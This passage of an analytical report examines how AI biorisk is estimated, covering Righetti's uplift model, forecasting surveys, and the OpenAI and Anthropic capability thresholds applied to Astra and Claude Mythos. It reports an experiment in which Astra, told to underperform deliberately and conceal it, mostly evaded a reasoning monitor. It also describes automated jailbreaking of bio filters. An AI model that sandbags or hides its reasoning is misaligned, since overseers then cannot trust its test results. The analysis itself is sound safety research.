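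The choice also affects comparisons with policy thresholds. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, roughly the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety policy. But expected harm normally means an average, and his published range for yearly deaths fits a lognormal distribution whose average is about four times its median. A company that compared the average with its threshold would therefore find a considerably larger risk in the same model.

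### The reviewers and the forecasting survey

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, to make their own estimates. He advised them to spend about five hours on the task. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave a range for each parameter and saw the result the model calculated from their answers. They then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's result. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

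The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a larger survey, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters directly estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

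| | Deaths that define the epidemic | Yearly chance without the AI capabilities | Yearly chance with them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| All eleven reviewers | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| The six experts among them | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |

Righetti presents his expert reviewers' medians as similar to his own, and the differences are small compared with the width of everyone's ranges. The medians differ more in the proportional increases they imply than in their levels. The reviewers thought that the number of capable people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, and that the risk would triple. On some parameters, individual reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap.

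Even these ratios don't describe any one person's view, because the median on each question can come from a different person. The experts' median for expected deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, while their median for the risk triples. Taken together, these figures would mean that AI made each epidemic less deadly, which nobody proposed.

The institute's survey covers more routes to an epidemic than Righetti's model, including laboratory accidents, but it counts only epidemics ten times as large. The first difference raises its estimate and the second lowers it, so the similar numbers could be partly a coincidence. The estimates also aren't fully independent. Righetti used the institute's survey as evidence for several of his parameters, recruited his five superforecasters from its participants and showed his reviewers his reasoning before they answered. However, he says he didn't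 know the survey's overall risk estimate when he made his own, which makes the match between those two estimates more informative.

After seeing the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this may be because they had seen one another's forecasts by then, not because they had learned anything about the risk.

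### How uncertainty grows from stage to stage

Righetti's estimates become less certain as he adds parameters.

| Without AI help | Estimate | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to build a virus | 89,000 | 23,000 to 405,000 | 18 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | 70 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 | 240 |

His reviewers' ranges widened similarly, from about a factor of 10 for the number of people to about 1,000 for deaths. One reviewer complained that the process seemed to compound any errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

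How fast the uncertainty grows depends on whether the errors are related. Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) for a typical laboratory task. If an attack had five stages, each with this uplift and interval, the combined uplift would be 1.4^5, or about 5.4.

If the errors at the five stages are independent, overestimates at some stages will partly cancel underestimates at others. On a natural logarithmic scale, the interval for one stage extends about 0.63 either side of the middle. This distance grows with the square root of the number of stages, so for the product of five stages it is √5 × 0.63 = 1.41. Since e^1.41 is 4.1, the combined range runs from the central estimate divided by 4.1 to the central estimate multiplied by 4.1, or about 1.3 to 22.

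If all five estimates share the same error, the errors don't cancel out. AI might then make the attack five times less likely to succeed (an uplift of 0.74 at every stage, for a total of 0.2) or more than a hundred times more likely (2.62 at every stage, for a total of 123). The estimates plausibly share some error because they would probably come from similar tests. For example, if volunteers working with harmless materials benefit less from AI than a determined attacker would, every stage estimate is too low.

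This calculation is arithmetic rather than an estimate of risk, because nobody has measured uplift at five real stages, and it is very unlikely to be the same at each. The upper figures are also often impossible, since no stage can succeed more than 100% of the time. An uplift of 2.62 is possible only at a stage that succeeds less than 38% of the time without AI. All five stages can reach it only if the whole attack succeeds less than about 0.8% of the time without AI. At a stage that already succeeds 80% of the time, AI can multiply the success rate by at most 1.25, so even an uplift of 1.4 is impossible.

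### Links between stages

Multiplying conditional probabilities assumes that an analyst knows what one stage passes to the next. In an intrusion, this might be a password. A tester can log in with it, see which systems it opens and start the next test from there. The password may later stop working, for example if the company resets its accounts, but the tester can usually find out within minutes and trace the cause in the logs.

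Each biological stage passes a physical product to the next, and a pass-or-fail test hides much of the variation in that product's quality. Suppose 20 of 100 people pass a production test without AI, 15 with a good product and 5 with a poor one. A good product works at the next stage 80% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time, so on average 12.5 people succeed at both stages. With AI, 40 people pass, 20 with a good product and 20 with a poor one, and on average 18 succeed at both stages. The uplift is 2 at the first stage but only 1.44 across both. Testers could predict this only if they measured the quality of each product and knew how quality affects the next stage.

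A fault may also show up only at a later stage. A biological agent can lose its effect without anyone noticing, whereas an intruder's failed login leaves a record. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make and spray a biological agent, and Righetti mentions both unsterile production and failed spraying as problems. An observer who knows only that the attack failed can't tell whether to lower the probability of successful production, successful release or both.

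Safe trials don't provide the missing evidence on how one stage affects the next. Hong and colleagues' results show how often people who succeed at one task also succeed at another, which is some evidence about skill. But the tasks were unconnected, so the results don't show whether a product that passed the first test would have been good enough for the second.

Researchers can't lawfully or ethically test whether releasing a dangerous biological agent would cause harm, so they have to estimate this last step. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. This gives 16%, which he rounds to about 20%. The forecasting survey's answers about whether a suitable virus is already known clustered at opposite ends of the scale, so Righetti gave the survey little weight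 and relied largely on private conversations with experts. Readers therefore can't trace the 20% to published evidence.

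## Which cyber methods carry over to weapons-risk estimates

The cyber methods for making an estimate mostly carry over to biological attacks. An analyst can build a biological model as explicit as SaferAI's cyber models, using the same kinds of questions and the same arithmetic. But biological attacks are too rare for analysts to check whether the model is right, so most of the cyber methods for correcting an estimate don't carry over.

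### Questions, rules and actor classes

SaferAI's experts estimate each stage on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one. A question about biological attacks should also specify which attackers have completed the previous stage. Righetti gives every science graduate who can make a virus the same 26% chance of succeeding outside the laboratory, including the 2 million who would need AI to make it. He assumes that AI's help with planning makes up for the weaker skills of those 2 million. If their chance were 13%, AI would multiply the number of graduates able to attack by six instead of eleven. Asking other experts separately about the graduates who need AI would show whether they share his assumption.

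AND and OR rules matter because Righetti's model multiplies all its parameters, even though attackers may have alternatives within a stage. Suppose 10% of groups could learn a missing skill and 20% could, independently, recruit someone who has it. Under an OR rule, where either route is enough, 28% get past the obstacle. If AI doubles the share who can learn the skill, the total rises to 36%, an uplift factor of 1.29. A trial that tested only learning would measure an uplift factor of 2.

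Modelling actor classes separately shows whose share of the risk grows with AI, which a model with one average attacker can't show. Under Righetti's central values, AI reduces biology PhDs' share of the risk from 74% to 21% and raises the graduates' share from 19% to 60%.

Righetti's classes don't include state programmes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several state actors probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. State programmes already have laboratories and trained staff, so trials with novices provide almost no evidence about how much AI would help them, and an analyst would have to estimate that uplift separately.

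### Sensitivity analysis and published reasons

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain input most affects the result. Murray and colleagues recommend using it to decide which experiment to run next.

If a laboratory trial established the exact number of capable people in Righetti's model, the range for the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI would narrow. The top of the range would be about 23 times the bottom, down from 70 times, assuming the errors are independent and roughly lognormal. The remaining uncertainty comes from how many of these people try and how often a release causes an epidemic. Research on those two questions could therefore narrow the estimate at least as much as better laboratory trials.

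Publishing the reasons for each number helps reviewers catch mistakes. Murray and colleagues tested this by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the same check would be easy to run on a biological estimate.

Some of the reasoning in a biological model, such as which agents could cause an epidemic, would be dangerous to publish, so only vetted reviewers could check it. Murray and colleagues also expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than AI and cybersecurity, so there may be fewer suitable reviewers. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

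### A harmless sequence of laboratory tasks

The closest safe counterpart to a cyber range would be a series of laboratory tasks with harmless materials, in which participants must use what they made in one task for the next. Hong and colleagues kept their tasks unconnected. A connected series would show how often a poor product from an early task ruins a later task.

Researchers could measure this effect directly by taking the participants who pass the first task and replacing the products of a random subset with good ones made by staff. If 60% of the people with staff-made products then complete the second task, compared with 30% of those using their own, poor quality at the first stage is halving success at the second. An analyst could use that figure to correct an estimate made by multiplying separate pass rates.

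The series would leave much of the pathway untested. It couldn't show how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get controlled materials without being caught, or whether a dangerous agent would behave like the harmless substitute. Estimates of release and spread would still depend entirely on judgement. The designers would have to avoid teaching participants a dangerous process, which limits how closely the series could resemble one. The series would probably also produce few completions, as Hong and colleagues' trial did.

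### Too few attacks to correct the model

If two analysts disagree about whether an intrusion method succeeds 2% or 6% of the time, complete records of 1,000 attempts would settle the question. A 2% rate would produce about 20 successes and a 6% rate about 60, and chance would rarely raise the first number above 30 or lower the second below 45.

Righetti's two estimates for the yearly chance of an epidemic, 0.15% without AI help and 1.05% with it, are much further apart in relative terms. But the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate (0.9985^10) and 90% at the higher one (0.9895^10). Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should therefore give the lower one a probability of only 52% after a decade without an epidemic. It would take about 330 years without one to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, and AI would be very different long before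 then.

A single epidemic would be more informative. At least one epidemic in a ten-year period is nearly seven times as likely at the higher rate, so after seeing one, the same person should put the probability of the higher rate at 87%. But that evidence would come too late to help the victims, and investigators would also have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate.

Reports of misuse could provide some evidence earlier. The Florida radio station WDBO reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Counting such cases might help estimate how many people try. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so the counts would probably miss careful attackers and include some innocent scientists.

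### Repeated attempts, average losses and partial success

The assumption that attackers can easily retry doesn't carry over to laboratory stages, but it does carry over to getting past an AI model's safeguards, which an attacker may have to do before the model will help. Evaluators can run thousands of these attempts by computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is an OR rule for the attacker, who needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

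Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to find weaknesses at least as well as the combined participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Analysts could use results from such a system to estimate how many attackers get unrestricted help.

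Average annual loss is a useful measure for ransomware because attacks are frequent. SaferAI's small-company model implies about 128 successful attacks a year, so if the model is right, the harm in most years should be fairly close to the average. Deaths in any given year are unlikely to be close to Righetti's average of 2,000, because almost every year would have no epidemic of the kind that estimate covers, and a typical one would kill about a million people.

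A biological estimate is clearer if it gives the chance of exceeding a particular number of deaths. Half of the epidemics in Righetti's model kill more than about a million people, so the yearly chance of an epidemic that large is about 0.08% without AI help and 0.5% with it.

Treating each attack as a success or a failure suits epidemics better than ransomware. A ransomware gang can profit from a partly successful attack and spend the money on its next attempt. Someone who produces a biological agent but fails to release it causes no epidemic and makes no money, though they may learn from the attempt. Treating attacks this way doesn't suit agents that don't spread from person to person, because a badly executed release could still kill some people.

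### The objection that cyber is a weak model

Cyber models may be less well supported than the comparison so far assumes. Companies rarely publish failed attacks, and hardly anyone publishes success rates for individual stages. Nobody has the records of 1,000 attempts that would settle the argument between the two analysts. SaferAI's 65% figure for lateral movement is a judgement, as are many of Righetti's numbers.

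Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data and add that AI capability and attack rates are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI. Even so, people would notice some errors in cyber estimates. One of the team's models predicts that each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large, and if it doesn't appear, at least one of the model's numbers is wrong.

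Explicit models are also useful when nobody can check the total, because they show where people disagree. Righetti expects AI to multiply the number of capable people by eleven and the risk by seven, while his expert reviewers' medians imply factors of just under five and three. In both cases, the factor for risk is about 0.64 times the factor for people. Judging by the medians, their disagreement about uplift is therefore almost entirely about how many people AI would make capable. Laboratory trials can help to answer that question, but they could not resolve a disagreement about how many people want to attack.

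### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds

Long before anyone settles such disagreements, AI developers have to decide whether to release a model, and they rely on capability thresholds for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

The table paraphrases the thresholds. OpenAI's come from its system card for Astra, except cyber High, which comes from the framework as Jackson and colleagues quote it. Anthropic's CB-1 comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, and its CB-2 comes from a news summary on the trading platform Webull.

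| Threshold | What the AI model must be able to do | Evidence the wording calls for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cyber High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | End-to-end or stage |
| OpenAI cyber Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Stage for the first condition, end-to-end for the second |
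| OpenAI biological High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Human uplift |
| OpenAI biological Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention | Expert uplift for the first condition, end-to-end for the second |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Human uplift over the whole chain |
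| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the scarce human expertise needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons | Expert-level capability, compared with what human specialists provide |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do by itself, so evaluators can test them without human volunteers. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. Jackson and colleagues show that Amazon and Microsoft instead define their cyber thresholds by how much a model helps a person of a given skill level. OpenAI defines its High level in a similar way in biology, where uplift is much harder to measure.

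### The decision on Astra's cyber level

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it was certain that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach to biology in 2025.

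Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

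This evidence is mostly about finding and exploiting flaws, which matches the first condition for Critical. Because either condition is enough, OpenAI didn't have to show that Astra could complete a whole attack. The first condition still requires judgement, since the threshold doesn't define how many systems count as "many". AISI's range results are closer to the second condition, although no security team defended the range.

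The tests have also changed quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned that its models might soon reach High, citing capture-the-flag scores that had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Less than a year later, it retired that test because scores were too close to the maximum.

### The decision on Astra's biological level

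As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. It considered red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory uplift studies, along with four tests of laboratory knowledge. Three of those tests use the 80th-percentile expert score as the cut-off, and the tacit-knowledge test uses the experts' consensus score.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
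| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Faults in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse might know the answer. Astra scores above three of the four cut-offs when refusals count as correct, and above two when they don't. On the tacit knowledge test, counting them raises Astra's score by 16 of the 60 questions.

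The tacit knowledge test covers five stages of creating a biological threat but produces a single score. If each stage had 12 questions, a model could score 90% overall while getting half the questions about one stage wrong. Developers would provide much better evidence for a risk model if they published a score for each stage.

None of the four tests measures how much a novice improves with AI, which is what the threshold concerns. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory uplift studies could change its conclusion. Until those studies are done, the decision depends on the assumption that laboratory skill is a main bottleneck and that a model able to answer these questions can help a novice overcome it.

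OpenAI decided Astra hadn't reached Critical in biology because it scored below the cut-off on all four tests of biological design. In these tests, models predict unpublished laboratory results for stand-ins such as a human protein and viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI set three of the cut-offs partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it says choosing cut-offs was difficult.

The conclusion relies on an AND rule. A model that can't do the design work can't complete the full engineering cycle alone, however good it is at the other stages. The argument is weaker for the threshold's other condition, help for an expert. An expert may be able to do the design work but need help with a different stage, and these four tests don't measure that help.

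Low scores are also hard to trust if a model can underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. Because Astra was following instructions, this isn't evidence that the biological scores were false. But Murray and colleagues warn that if tests underestimate a model's abilities, every risk estimate based on them will be too low. They expect that if analysts explicitly included the probability of such an error, it would outweigh every other parameter. Their warning applies equally to biology and cyber.

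### Anthropic's decisions

*CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The evidence included specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. CB-1 is about people with basic technical backgrounds, so evidence about experts' time justifies caution but doesn't establish novice uplift.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. According to Webull's summary, Anthropic stops short of claiming that its models can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop such weapons. It rates the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. The report covers February to July 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

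According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed its rating for known weapons after finding that some safety filters had been off for eleven months. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull's summary. The rating therefore changed because attackers might have had easier access to the models, not because the models had become more capable.

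### Revisions since October 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. No new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new requirements for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI model is safe in a particular setting, and for a safety review before each new stage of development. An analyst could use a biological risk model as evidence in a safety case, stating its weakest assumptions openly.

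On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI companies share a set of capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A company would have to show that it could monitor a model before going past the first threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure and compare, but it is less directly related to an attack than any of the tests OpenAI used for Astra. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help with a particular stage of an attack, so analysts would still need separate evidence to estimate uplift.
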